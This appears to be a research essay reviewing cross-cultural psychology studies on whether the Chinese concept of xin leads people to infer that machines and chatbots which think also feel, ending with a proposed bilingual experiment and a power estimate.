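In an invented example, researchers in two countries find a thinking factor and a feeling factor, and every capacity loads 0.8 on its own factor and zero on the other. Any two thinking capacities then correlate at 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8), as do any two feeling capacities. In the first country, the factors correlate at only 0.2, so a thinking capacity and a feeling capacity correlate at 0.13 (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8). In the second, the factors correlate at 0.7, so the same pair correlates at 0.45. Both countries get the same description, "two separate groups". But if scores on the two factors are equally spread out, a one-point rise in thinking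 goes with a rise in feeling of 0.2 in the first country and 0.7 in the second. The cultural argument is about how strongly thinking and feeling are related, which can't be learned from the number of groups.

(The choice of method can also hide it. Some forms of rotation require the factors to be uncorrelated, and a researcher who uses one of them cannot then report how closely the factors are related.)

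In the American ratings that Weisman and colleagues analysed, for example, heart was a separate group but still rose with mind for beings credited with bodily sensation.

The Chinese result is therefore strong evidence against the idea that people in China have one undivided category for thinking and feeling, but almost no evidence against the idea that they infer one from the other. A first test of the second idea would not require a new survey, since the five-country team has made its data public. Someone could fit the equation from the American ratings to the Chinese adults' answers and check whether the coefficient for mind alone, which was about zero for Americans, is clearly positive.

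### Emotion and intelligence in Japan

Japanese writing uses the same character, 心, and Takahashi and colleagues report enough detail to show how closely Japanese respondents connect thinking with feeling. They surveyed 500 people aged 17 to 75, half of them women, through an internet survey company. Each person rated an adult friend, a baby, a frog, a tree, a communication robot, a supercomputer and a god, all presented by name only, without pictures or descriptions. The ratings covered the 18 mental capacities from the 2007 American-led study and 21 pairs of opposite words, such as cold and warm.

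The capacity ratings produced the familiar dimensions of experience and agency. Experience scores correlated at .80 with scores on the emotion dimension from the opposites, and agency scores correlated at .75 with scores on the intelligence dimension. This looks like a clear separation of feeling from thinking in a country that shares the character for xin.

The loadings are less clear-cut. The squared loadings on the experience dimension add up to its full share of the variance before rotation, so the analysis evidently didn't rotate the dimensions. Without rotation, the first dimension captures whatever all the capacities have in common. All 18 capacities, including memory, planning and thought, load at least .62 on it. "Experience" is therefore a misleading name for this dimension, which is closer to an overall amount of mind. The second dimension explains 12% of the variance, against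 63% for the first, and contrasts planning and memory with hunger, pain and fear.

Each capacity's two loadings allow only a rough calculation of how its ratings correlated with ratings of thought, because the two dimensions leave about a quarter of the variance unexplained.

| Capacity | Loading on "experience" | Loading on "agency" | Approximate correlation with thought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
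| Planning | .65 | .59 | .75 |
| Pride | .84 | .15 | .71 |
| Memory | .62 | .47 | .68 |
| Joy | .87 | −.21 | .59 |
| Fear | .77 | −.49 | .39 |
| Pain | .76 | −.52 | .37 |
| Hunger | .68 | −.57 | .29 |

Ratings of pride correlate with ratings of thought about as strongly as ratings of memory do, and joy correlates almost as strongly. The correlations for hunger, pain and fear are much weaker. These Japanese respondents separated thought from bodily need and alarm, but only slightly from the more social emotions. That fits the idea behind xin better than the names of the dimensions suggest. But it also resembles the American results, in which "having thoughts" tended to go with pride, so it isn't evidence of a difference between the two countries. The correlations are probably also higher than they would be for any single target, since people rate an adult friend above a tree on nearly everything.

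The result is even odder in the questionnaire about opposites, where "rational" and "emotional" both load .73 on the dimension called emotion. They differ only on the smaller second dimension, where "rational" loads .53 and "emotional" −.38. The layout may partly explain this. In most pairs, the more flattering word (kind, friendly, responsible, intelligent) was on the right, so anyone who liked a target could mark the right-hand side throughout. A strong first dimension would then reflect approval as much as any theory of mind.

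Takahashi and colleagues report that the robot and the supercomputer scored higher than an adult human on agency, and they suggest that Japanese people may attribute more agency to machines than Westerners do. If they calculated the scores from these loadings, that comparison is unreliable. Hunger, pain and fear count negatively towards the agency score, so a machine scores higher if respondents think it never gets hungry, and an adult scores lower because they think people do. The robot could outscore the adult even if every respondent thought the adult was better at planning.

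The survey also found no significant correlation between respondents' ages and their scores for any target. If older Japanese people held a more unified concept that younger people were losing, scores might be expected to vary with age. However, the researchers tested only the scores, not how closely thinking and feeling went together at each age.

### When people think children begin to feel and reason

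In *How Does the Mind Grow?*, Meng, Oguni and colleagues (2026) found a different division by asking adults in Australia, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States when they think various mental capacities first emerge in a child. The study did not include China, so it can't show anything directly about people there.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Across Cultures, People Share Beliefs on How Children's Minds Grow* describes the survey, which covered 40 abilities and hundreds of people recruited online. In every country, the answers fell along two dimensions. People thought that one set of abilities, including seeing, detecting sounds, fear, hunger and pain, appears early and that the other, including remembering events and making choices, comes later. Meng, a developmental psychologist at Nagoya University, had expected some cultural differences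 and called the result "very unexpected".

When people judge when capacities appear, they group seeing with hunger and fear, whereas Americans who judged robots and beetles grouped it with memory, probably because the question was different. Newborn babies look around and cry long before they can describe what happened yesterday, so people who know babies will date seeing and fear to about the same time. When the researchers asked a Japanese sample to sort the abilities into "nature" and "nurture", participants were more likely to put the later ones under nurture. People's judgements about when capacities appear may therefore reflect what they think children have to learn, rather than which capacities they regard as parts of one faculty.

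These beliefs about child development also don't test the cultural argument, which concerns thinking without feeling. If fear comes before reflection, every child who reflects already feels, so someone in Japan or Mexico who believes this has never had to consider a thinker without feelings. A machine that plans and remembers without having been a baby is a new case, and beliefs about children don't determine how people will judge it. In the Association for Psychological Science article, Meng says there is "no single fixed view of the mind", because how people perceive it depends on the perspective they take. That is a good reason to be careful with any study that infers a culture's concept of mind from one type of question.

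### From the classical xin to "heart" and "brain"

The meaning of xin may have been changing even in antiquity. In *The Prevalence of Mind–Body Dualism in Early China*, Slingerland and Chudek (2011) measured how writers used the word in surviving Chinese texts from before 221 BCE. *Journal Articles*, a page on Slingerland's website, describes the method as sampling passages from a large body of texts and having people code them independently. They report that xin was the only organ writers regularly contrasted with the physical body. They also report that during the Warring States period, the last centuries before 221 BCE, writers came to associate xin less with emotions and more with higher cognitive abilities. Klein and Klein, in *Did the Chinese Have a Change of Heart?*, object that differences in genre largely produce the apparent change, that the coding may not measure dualism properly,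 and that scholars disagree sharply about when the texts were written. If Slingerland and Chudek are right, the classical word was already becoming less associated with feeling, which weakens the ancient half of the cultural argument. But the argument can survive either outcome because it predicts how people alive now will judge a chatbot. Ancient usage could have shaped their concept only if it was passed down to them, and xin could have become more unified or more divided since 300 BCE.

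Modern speech is more directly relevant to the question. In *The Contemporary Cognitive Value of Differentiating Between "Heart" and "Brain"*, Wang Qian (2023) observes that Chinese people know the brain does the thinking, yet still tell each other to study "with heart" (用心, *yongxin*). They can't simply replace the word "heart" with "brain" either. A considerate person is "close to the heart" (贴心), and calling them "close to the brain" would be absurd.

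According to Wang, speakers choose between *yongxin* and *dongnao* (动脑, "using the brain") depending on the subject. When they talk about learning technical material or following rules, they use *dongnao*, and *yongxin*, if it comes up at all, only means being conscientious. When they talk about relationships and duties to other people, they speak of a sincere heart, and *dongnao* only means working out the practical steps. Wang himself distinguishes the terms more sharply. For him, *dongnao* is reasoning by rules, while *yongxin* takes in a situation as a whole and joins knowledge, feeling and will. He assigns *dongnao* mainly to the left half of the brain and *yongxin* to the right half and the limbic system, a set of structures involved in emotion. This simplifies how the brain works, but his observations about usage don't depend on it.

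If Wang describes ordinary usage correctly, modern Chinese has a common word for thinking that leaves feeling out. The cultural argument assumes that Westerners have this idea of thinking and that people who hold the concept of xin lack it, or at least don't use it first. But Wang also says that many people notice no real difference between the two expressions and have come to regard using the brain as one way of using the heart. For them, a machine that reasons well might already be doing some of what the heart does.

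The continued use of the word xin is poor evidence for either reading, because translators changed what it refers to. Wang traces the confusion to the period when Western learning entered China and scholars used familiar Chinese terms to express it. Japanese scholars translated "idealism", the philosophical doctrine, as "only-xin theory" (唯心论), and the term then passed into Chinese. "Mind" became xin or a compound of xin, the "mind-body relation" became the relation of xin and body, and "psychology" became the study of the principles of xin (心理学). Psychology textbooks in China today still have the old character in their titles, but they teach Western distinctions. Wang thinks these terms have almost nothing to do with the traditional meaning of *yongxin*.

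Wang worries that people are losing the ability to think with the heart, and he bases this on everyday observations. He writes that modern Chinese people all understand what *yongxin* means, but few can explain what it is or how to do it. Schools reward knowledge gained with the brain, and managers rely on figures and regulations. One of his examples is an office that required a patient in a vegetative state to appear in person for a disability certificate. Officials have been heartless in every century, so this example doesn't show a decline, and Wang offers no measurements that would. His article is best read as an attentive native speaker's testimony about how people talk.

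Wang regards AI as mainly an artificial version of *dongnao* and cites a former head of Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, who called the computer the best left brain. He thinks even the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, measures only an ability of the brain, because it relies on language. He thinks that what people understand about each other without words belongs to the heart, and that machines cannot imitate it. A Chinese speaker who makes the same distinction can therefore say in everyday Chinese that a chatbot reasons but does not feel. Wang's article can't show how many people make this distinction when they rate an actual machine.

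## Whether Chinese and other East Asian respondents credit machines with more feeling

Several surveys have found that Chinese adults see more human qualities in machines than American adults do. The cultural argument predicts this, but so do explanations that have nothing to do with xin. Unlike those explanations, the cultural argument also predicts that Chinese respondents' ratings of a machine's feeling will rise more steeply as the machine seems to think better. None of the comparisons with China described below was designed to measure this. Most compared averages, and some used questions about friendliness or enjoyment instead of feeling.

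### Comparisons that include China

*Subhuman, Inhuman, and Superhuman* (Haslam, Suitner and colleagues, 2008) examined which mental capacities people in Australia, China and Italy think animals and robots lack compared with humans. The question came from a theory that dehumanization, the denial of full humanity to other people, takes two forms, likening them to animals and likening them to robots. Beliefs were consistent across the three countries. Respondents thought that animals lacked higher cognitive powers and refined emotion but had better perception than humans, and that robots chiefly lacked emotion and desire.

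So Chinese respondents were already drawing the contrast that the cultural argument treats as Western. This is a serious problem for any version of the argument that says people who hold the concept of xin find an unfeeling machine hard to imagine. It is less of a problem for a version that claims only a difference of degree. Suppose, using invented ratings, that Australians rated human emotion at 7 and robot emotion at 1, while Chinese respondents rated them at 7 and 3. Emotion could still be what robots chiefly lacked in both countries, even though Chinese respondents credited robots with a good deal more of it. The result is also dated, since hardly anyone in 2008 had talked with a machine that could keep up a conversation.

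*Imagining Others' Minds*, an article about children's role play, cites an earlier study in which adults in China and India scored higher than adults in the United States on an anthropomorphism questionnaire. Anthropomorphism is the tendency to see human qualities in non-human things. But the questionnaire covers animals and natural things as well as machines, so a high total mostly reflects a general readiness to see minds, which is *a* in the equation for the cultural argument.

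*How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance* comes closer to the pattern the argument describes. Chinese and American participants judged a service robot that showed the same human-like behavior to both groups. The Chinese participants rated it warmer and more human-like, but the two groups did not differ in how competent they found it. If warmth stands for feeling and competence for thinking, the Chinese participants saw more feeling in the robot but not more thinking.

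Both substitutions are imprecise. A waiter can be warm towards customers while feeling only boredom, and people may call a robot warm because it is pleasant to deal with. The article suggests that service robots seem warmer to Chinese people partly because they are small and slow, which suits Eastern preferences. Even if warmth measured feeling, a study of one robot could not show whether a difference reflects a steeper slope or a higher starting point.

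To separate the two, researchers have to vary how much mind the machine has. In *Robots are friends as well as foes*, Dang and Liu (2021) asked American and Chinese participants to judge a robot with either high or low mental abilities. They measured ambivalence, based on how far participants saw robots as an "ally" and as an "enemy", rather than how much feeling participants credited to them. Robots with more mind produced more mixed attitudes, and Americans had more mixed attitudes than Chinese participants.

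Ambivalence about a robot doesn't reliably show whether someone thinks it can feel. An American could be torn about a clever robot because it might take her job, yet be sure that it feels nothing, and a Chinese participant could be at ease with a robot he thinks can suffer. The experiment would have tested the coupling directly if the same participants had also rated the robots' capacity for pain and sadness.

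The largest recent comparison comes from two studies by Folk and colleagues (2025) on attitudes towards bonding with chatbots, reported in PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners*. The first compared 419 students of East Asian descent with 256 students of European descent at a Canadian university. The students said how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a chatbot, a friend or a stranger. Both groups preferred the friend to the chatbot, by 1.60 standard deviations among students of East Asian descent and 2.85 among those of European descent.

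One question in that study was closely relevant to the cultural argument. It asked to what extent the average robot has consciousness, and the East Asian students gave higher answers. Folk and colleagues estimated that the part of the difference in expected enjoyment explained by those answers was 0.06, and the remainder was 0.49, so beliefs about robot consciousness accounted for about a ninth of the difference. This figure is tentative because the researchers chose the question after the full anthropomorphism scale had failed to explain the difference.

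The second study surveyed 314 adults in China, 310 in Japan and 360 in the United States in their own languages. On a new eight-question scale of how much people anthropomorphize technology, the Chinese participants scored highest, followed by the Japanese and then the Americans. The Chinese participants also expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than talking to a stranger, while the Americans expected the opposite.

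This is probably the best evidence that Chinese adults, on average, see more human qualities in machines than Americans do. But participants in both studies never talked to a chatbot, and neither study compared a more capable chatbot with a less capable one. The Chinese participants also scored highest on animism, so a general tendency to see minds in things could explain at least part of the difference. Animism and seeing human qualities in technology are not quite the same, though, because people's beliefs about technology still helped to explain how much they expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot after the researchers controlled for animism.

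The study may also have a selection problem. Participants read a text conversation with either a chatbot or another person, and later had to say which it was. About a third of the Chinese participants got this wrong, compared with about a tenth of the Americans, and the researchers excluded them all. The main differences in attitude remained when the researchers put these people back in, which is reassuring, but that analysis includes a fair number of answers from people who had not read carefully.

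### Companies that intend but do not feel

People attribute plans but not feelings to companies as well as to machines. In *Intuitions about Consciousness* (2008), the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people how natural various sentences about a fictional company sounded. Participants found it natural to say that the company intended, wanted or believed something, but odd to say that it was feeling pain or experiencing great joy. They also found it more natural to say that a company was upset about something than that it was *feeling* upset.

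In *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?* (2010), Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian repeated the test with respondents in Hong Kong and the United States. The title refers to a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in which the population of China is organised to do the work of a single brain. The Hong Kong respondents were more willing than the Americans to attribute feelings to groups, and the three philosophers concluded that the intuition that groups feel nothing is to some extent culturally specific.

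This gives the cultural argument some support. A company, much like a chatbot, plans and has no body of its own, and the difference between Hong Kong and the United States is in the predicted direction. The difference is also in the attribution of feeling itself, not in warmth or enjoyment.

The comparison has a weakness, though, because a company is made up of people. Someone who says that a firm is sad about its founder's death may mean only that its employees are sad, and that sentence will sound more natural where people think of a firm and its staff as one unit. A chatbot has no employees whose feelings such a sentence could describe. How natural a sentence sounds also depends on idiom, not just belief. And like the service robot, the companies did not vary in how well they thought, so the result does not show whether judgements of thinking and feeling are coupled.

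### What people report after talking to a language model

In the first study of *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o for about four minutes in their own language. They then rated the chatbot from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike). The samples were nationally representative, with 200 participants from the United States and 100 from each of the other countries.

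The countries fell into two clusters. Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil had an average rating of 3.98, while the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea averaged 3.29. The difference is moderate, at a little under 0.6 standard deviations. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues identified the clusters from the results, so some gap between them was bound to appear, and the grouping of the countries is more interesting than the gap.

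Japan and South Korea did not stand apart from the United States and Germany, as they should have if a shared East Asian heritage led people to see chatbots as more human. The high ratings came from countries as different as Nigeria and Brazil. China was not one of the ten countries, so Chinese respondents might have fallen into either cluster. Still, the result is a reason not to treat "East Asian" as one category, or to assume that when a country gives higher ratings than the United States, something in Chinese thought must be the cause.

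For Japan, this result seems to conflict with Folk and colleagues, whose Japanese participants anthropomorphized technology more than Americans did. This may be because Folk and colleagues asked about technology in general, while Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked about one chatbot after a real conversation. People who grew up with friendly robots in cartoons might think of robots in general as companions and still find an actual chatbot rather mechanical.

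Ratings of how "humanlike" a chatbot is also reflect how it converses rather than whether it seems to feel. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked participants what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% mentioned whether it understood their point of view and 23% mentioned its speed. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Respondents in a country could therefore rate a chatbot as very humanlike mainly because it answered smoothly in the local language.

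In their second study, with 2,400 people in six countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied the chatbot's manner. The most humanlike version had a name, wrote informally, varied its response time, showed warmth and asked friendly follow-up questions. People rated it 0.39 points more humanlike than the plainest version, but not significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious. The increase in the humanlike rating was significant in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan, though the researchers treat these country results as exploratory. Because the study varied the chatbot's social behaviour and not its abilities, even a clear difference between countries would not have been a difference in coupling.

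A smaller Korean study, *Identifying Features That Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-Based AI* (Kang, Yun and colleagues, 2025), examined more closely what makes an AI seem conscious. Three researchers scored each of 99 passages from conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on eight features, including knowledge, logical reasoning, empathy and the expression of the AI's own emotions. Then 123 South Korean adults rated how conscious the AI seemed in each passage, from 1 to 5.

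Because every participant rated all 99 passages, Kang and colleagues could fit a separate equation for each person, relating the passages' features to that person's ratings. The equations were statistically significant for 82 people. Perceived consciousness rose when the AI reflected on its own inner states for 39 of these people, and when it expressed emotion for 35. It fell when the AI displayed knowledge for 39.

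This seems to count against the inference from "it thinks" to "it feels". Korean has an everyday word, *maeum*, that covers much of what English divides between "heart" and "mind", yet many of these participants saw less consciousness in a passage the more knowledge it displayed. But knowledge is only one part of thinking, and reflecting on one's own inner states is another. The participants may have been following a more specific rule, taking encyclopedic talk as a sign of a machine and self-reflection as a sign that an AI might be conscious.

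Several things limit the result. All the passages came from the same AI, so nobody compared more and less capable machines. Nearly all the participants were under 50 and had a degree. The study also had no comparison country, and Americans might well have responded to knowledge and emotion in the same way. The individual equations are the most useful part of the study for future research because they show that researchers can estimate a person's slope from that person's own ratings.

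People in countries without the concept of xin may already treat agency as a sign that AI will become conscious. *Cross-cultural perceptions of AI* reports a survey of 2,470 people in Australia, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ratings of AI's agency and experience both predicted how much consciousness people attributed to it. Experience was the better predictor for present AI, and agency was the better predictor for future AI. Someone who sees a machine planning well may therefore conclude that its successors will be conscious, even if it is not. The survey did not include China, so it provides only a baseline for comparison with Chinese respondents.

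### Other reasons why countries might differ

If Chinese respondents do credit machines with more feeling on average, xin would be one of several possible explanations. Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, propose history, religion and exposure as causes of the differences between Asian and Western attitudes to machines.

Yam and colleagues give historical and religious explanations that overlap. They argue that early societies everywhere probably believed in spirits that animated the natural world, and that Buddhism and Shinto kept a place for these spirits while Western religion and philosophy came to set humans apart. Medieval Christianity, for example, had a "great chain of being" that ranked everything from rocks up through plants, animals and humans to God. Yam and colleagues think this legacy leads Westerners to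 see machines as outsiders, and as a threat if they become too capable. They argue that in the East a machine can belong to the natural world as easily as anything else.

Exposure includes stories and direct experience. Japanese children grew up with Astro Boy and the helpful robot cat Doraemon, and American audiences with *The Terminator*. China's robot density, the number of robots relative to the population, grew by more than 400% between 2015 and 2020, compared with less than 45% in the United States. But familiarity doesn't always produce affection, and people who use robots also learn what robots can't do. Yam and colleagues describe a study in which Japanese and American participants both preferred humans to robots and associated robots with weapons, although the Japanese participants had seen more robots.

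Yam and colleagues say that most of these mechanisms remain untested. They were also trying to explain why people accept machines, which doesn't require believing that machines feel. Someone may accept a robot because they think it won't mind being switched off. Still, the accounts Yam and colleagues give can be used to predict how much feeling people attribute to machines, and those predictions can be compared with the cultural argument's.

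| Explanation | Where Chinese ratings of feeling should be higher | What should happen to the difference as a machine becomes more capable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Animism | For nearly everything, including kettles and rocks | It stays about the same |
| Exposure | Among people with more, or better, experience of machines | It depends on their experience |
| Western belief that humans are unique | For animals and machines that seem to rival humans | It may grow, because Americans resist |
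| Xin | For anything that respondents agree can think | It grows, because Chinese ratings of feeling follow ratings of thinking |

Existing evidence gives some support to each rival explanation. The higher Chinese scores in the second study by Folk and colleagues support animism, but in their Canadian sample the two groups of students saw robots differently even though they did not differ in animism. In support of exposure, Kang and colleagues found that Koreans who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more, thought AI consciousness more likely, with correlations of .34 and .31. However, people who suspect an AI is conscious may also be keener to talk to it.

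Exposure does not fully explain the difference either. In Folk and colleagues' second study, Japanese and American participants reported about the same exposure to advanced technology, yet the Japanese anthropomorphized it more. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no significant difference in humanlike ratings between heavy and light users of AI. In the Canadian study, East Asian students born outside Canada expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot slightly more than those born there, by a quarter of a standard deviation. This gap presumably comes from something they learned while growing up, which could be a religious outlook, a favourite cartoon or a concept of mind.

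The belief that humans are unique is the most difficult rival explanation, because it can produce the same difference between the two countries as xin. An American who feels threatened by capable machines might defend human uniqueness by insisting that machines have no inner life. She would insist more firmly as machines became more capable, so her feeling ratings would stay flat while her thinking ratings rose. For a Chinese respondent without that worry, both ratings would rise a little. Feeling ratings would then rise more steeply with thinking ratings in China, but the cause would be American defensiveness. A researcher could check for this by also asking about beings that don't seem threatening, such as an octopus that learns to open jars. If xin is responsible, Chinese respondents' feeling ratings should rise more steeply with their thinking ratings for these beings too.

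### Why ratings from different countries are hard to compare

The English word "feel" can refer to feeling a draught or feeling ashamed, so a translator into Chinese has to choose between several words. *Ganjue* (感觉) covers sensations and impressions, *ganzhi* (感知) is closer to "sense" or "perceive", and *qinggan* (情感) means emotion. A respondent could reasonably give a robot with a temperature sensor a high score for *ganzhi* and a low one for *qinggan*. "Mind" is even harder to translate. If the translator writes *xin*, the survey tests people's use of the word whose influence is in question. If the translator writes *xinzhi* (心智), a modern word for the mental faculties, the question emphasizes intellect. The usual check, translating the survey back into English, would not reveal either problem, since both words would probably be translated as "mind".

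Question wording matters a good deal, even without translation. In the ten-country study, 75% of participants rated GPT-4o towards the "conscious" end of the scale after their conversation. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, the median American put the chance that any AI had subjective experience at 5%. Differences in nationality are unlikely to explain so large a gap. People who rate a chatbot as "conscious" after four minutes may mean that it was alert and followed what they said, whereas the American survey gave respondents a definition that mentioned pleasure and pain.

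Psychologists have often found that East Asian respondents choose the middle of a scale more than Americans do, and this alone could produce the pattern that the cultural argument predicts. Suppose an American and a Chinese respondent have the same opinion of a machine, 60 out of 100 for thinking and 10 for feeling. The American gives those ratings, but the Chinese respondent moves each one 40% of the way towards 50 and gives 56 and 26. Her rating for feeling is then 16 points higher than the American's, and the gap between her two ratings is 30 points instead of 50.

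Pulling both ratings towards the middle of the scale by the same proportion changes their average and the gap between them, but not the slope. Suppose an American and a Chinese respondent both think that a simple machine deserves 60 for thinking and 10 for feeling, and that a better machine deserves 80 and 14. The American writes those numbers, so her feeling rating rises by 4 points while her thinking rating rises by 20, a slope of 0.2. The Chinese respondent writes 56 and 26 for the simple machine and 68 and 28.4 for the better one. Her feeling rating rises by 2.4 and her thinking rating by 12, which is also a slope of 0.2. The slope is less reliable at the bottom of the scale, where many Americans already put machine feeling. People who give a simple machine zero cannot show that they would have gone lower, which can make their slope look flatter than it is.

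Age can also affect national averages. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that humanlike ratings rise with age and then fall, with a peak at around 50 by their equation. Nationally representative samples from a young country and an old one will therefore differ in their ratings even if people of the same age give the same ratings in both. Chinese and American respondents also probably think of different products when they read "a chatbot", because, as Folk and colleagues point out, ChatGPT is not available in China.

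Even perfectly translated ratings might not express beliefs. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes ten attitudes that could lie behind the statement that a chatbot is conscious. In some, the speaker does not treat the statement as true. A company may imply that its product cares about customers in order to sell it. A survey respondent may give whatever answer seems expected, and a member of an online fan forum may call a chatbot conscious out of loyalty.

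Further along Peters's list, a user may imagine that the chatbot is conscious, as people do with cartoon characters. Others may treat it as conscious to be on the safe side, without judging that it is. The various kinds of belief, from half-belief to delusion, come after these. Peters notes that surveys of AI consciousness have relied on self-reports, which record what people say but not the attitude behind it.

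This makes comparisons between countries especially difficult, because the mixture of attitudes may differ. If speaking generously of a helpful machine is more polite in one country, or if people there are more used to companion chatbots and the playful talk that goes with them, their ratings of feeling will be higher even if they are no more likely to believe that machines feel. This could also produce a steeper slope, since people may be more inclined to play along with a more convincing chatbot.

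### A study that could isolate the concept

A study could separate the effect of language from that of nationality by recruiting people who grew up speaking Chinese and are fluent in English, then randomly assigning them to take it in one language or the other. The two groups would be alike, on average, in religion, education, age and experience with machines, so none of these could explain a difference between them. The difference could still come from habits associated with each language, such as where people mark a scale.

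Each participant would see several assistants with the same name, voice and appearance that differed only in the difficulty of the problems they could solve. The assistants should all say equally little about their emotions and inner lives, since Kang and colleagues found that such talk makes an AI seem more conscious. They should also be equally independent, because independence alone led Americans to rate the imaginary assistant Corion as more sentient. None should have a robot body, because people may be responding to how lifelike it looks.

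Participants would rate each assistant's thinking and feeling on several questions that separate bodily pain from sadness or shame. They would also rate a rock and a kettle, to measure their general readiness to see minds in things, and the weight or price of some ordinary objects, to show how they use the scale. To test whether people mean their answers, the researchers could offer a small bonus and ask how much of it they would give up to spare an assistant an experience described as unpleasant. People who are only being polite about a chatbot may be less willing to give up money for it.

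The main result would be the coupling, which is the difference in feeling scores between the most and least capable assistants divided by the difference in their thinking scores. Suppose that, in English, the most capable assistant scores 40 points higher than the least capable on thinking and 8 points higher on feeling. The coupling is 8 divided by 40, or 0.2. If the differences in Chinese are 40 and 20, the coupling is 0.5, which would support the cultural argument in its most direct test.

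The study should also test for the opposite reaction, in which people who see thinking and feeling as joined conclude that an unfeeling machine cannot really think. The researchers would tell a separate group that the assistant feels nothing, then ask how well it thinks. If the concept of xin influences these judgements, this information should lower ratings of thinking more in Chinese than in English. Without this group, the researchers might find that Chinese speakers are unimpressed by machines and miss that they hold the concept being tested.

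A difference between languages would still need to be linked to xin. After the ratings, participants could say whether a person could fully understand a friend's misfortune and feel nothing about it. If xin explains the difference, people who say no should show a stronger coupling between their ratings of thinking and feeling in machines, and more people should say no when the question is in Chinese. If the coupling differs between languages but the answers don't, something other than xin is responsible.

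Some earlier work compares cultures by the relationships between ratings instead of by average ratings. *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* describes an experiment on how participants from Korea, Japan, Germany and the United States see robots. It models the links between anthropomorphism and related tendencies, such as seeing robots as having minds or spirits, separately for the East Asian and Western groups. The same approach would work for the link between ratings of thinking and feeling, with Chinese participants added.

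A serious drawback of testing bilinguals is that they may use the same concept of mind in both languages, either because they learned the Western distinction along with English or because they keep xin when speaking it. If the two groups of bilinguals gave the same results, xin might have no influence on judgements of machines, or it might influence them whichever language people use. The study would therefore also need people in China who speak little English and Americans who speak no Chinese. These groups would differ in many ways besides language, but a large difference in coupling between them and none among the bilinguals would suggest that the words themselves are not the cause.

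The study would need roughly 550 bilinguals to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the invented figures above, where greater capability raises ratings of feeling by 12 points more in Chinese than in English. This assumes that ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and that each person rates one assistant, with about 136 people in each of four groups (a simple or a capable assistant, in Chinese or English). If the true difference were only 6 points, the study would need about 2,200 people. Having each person rate several assistants would reduce these numbers, but participants might then guess what the study is about.
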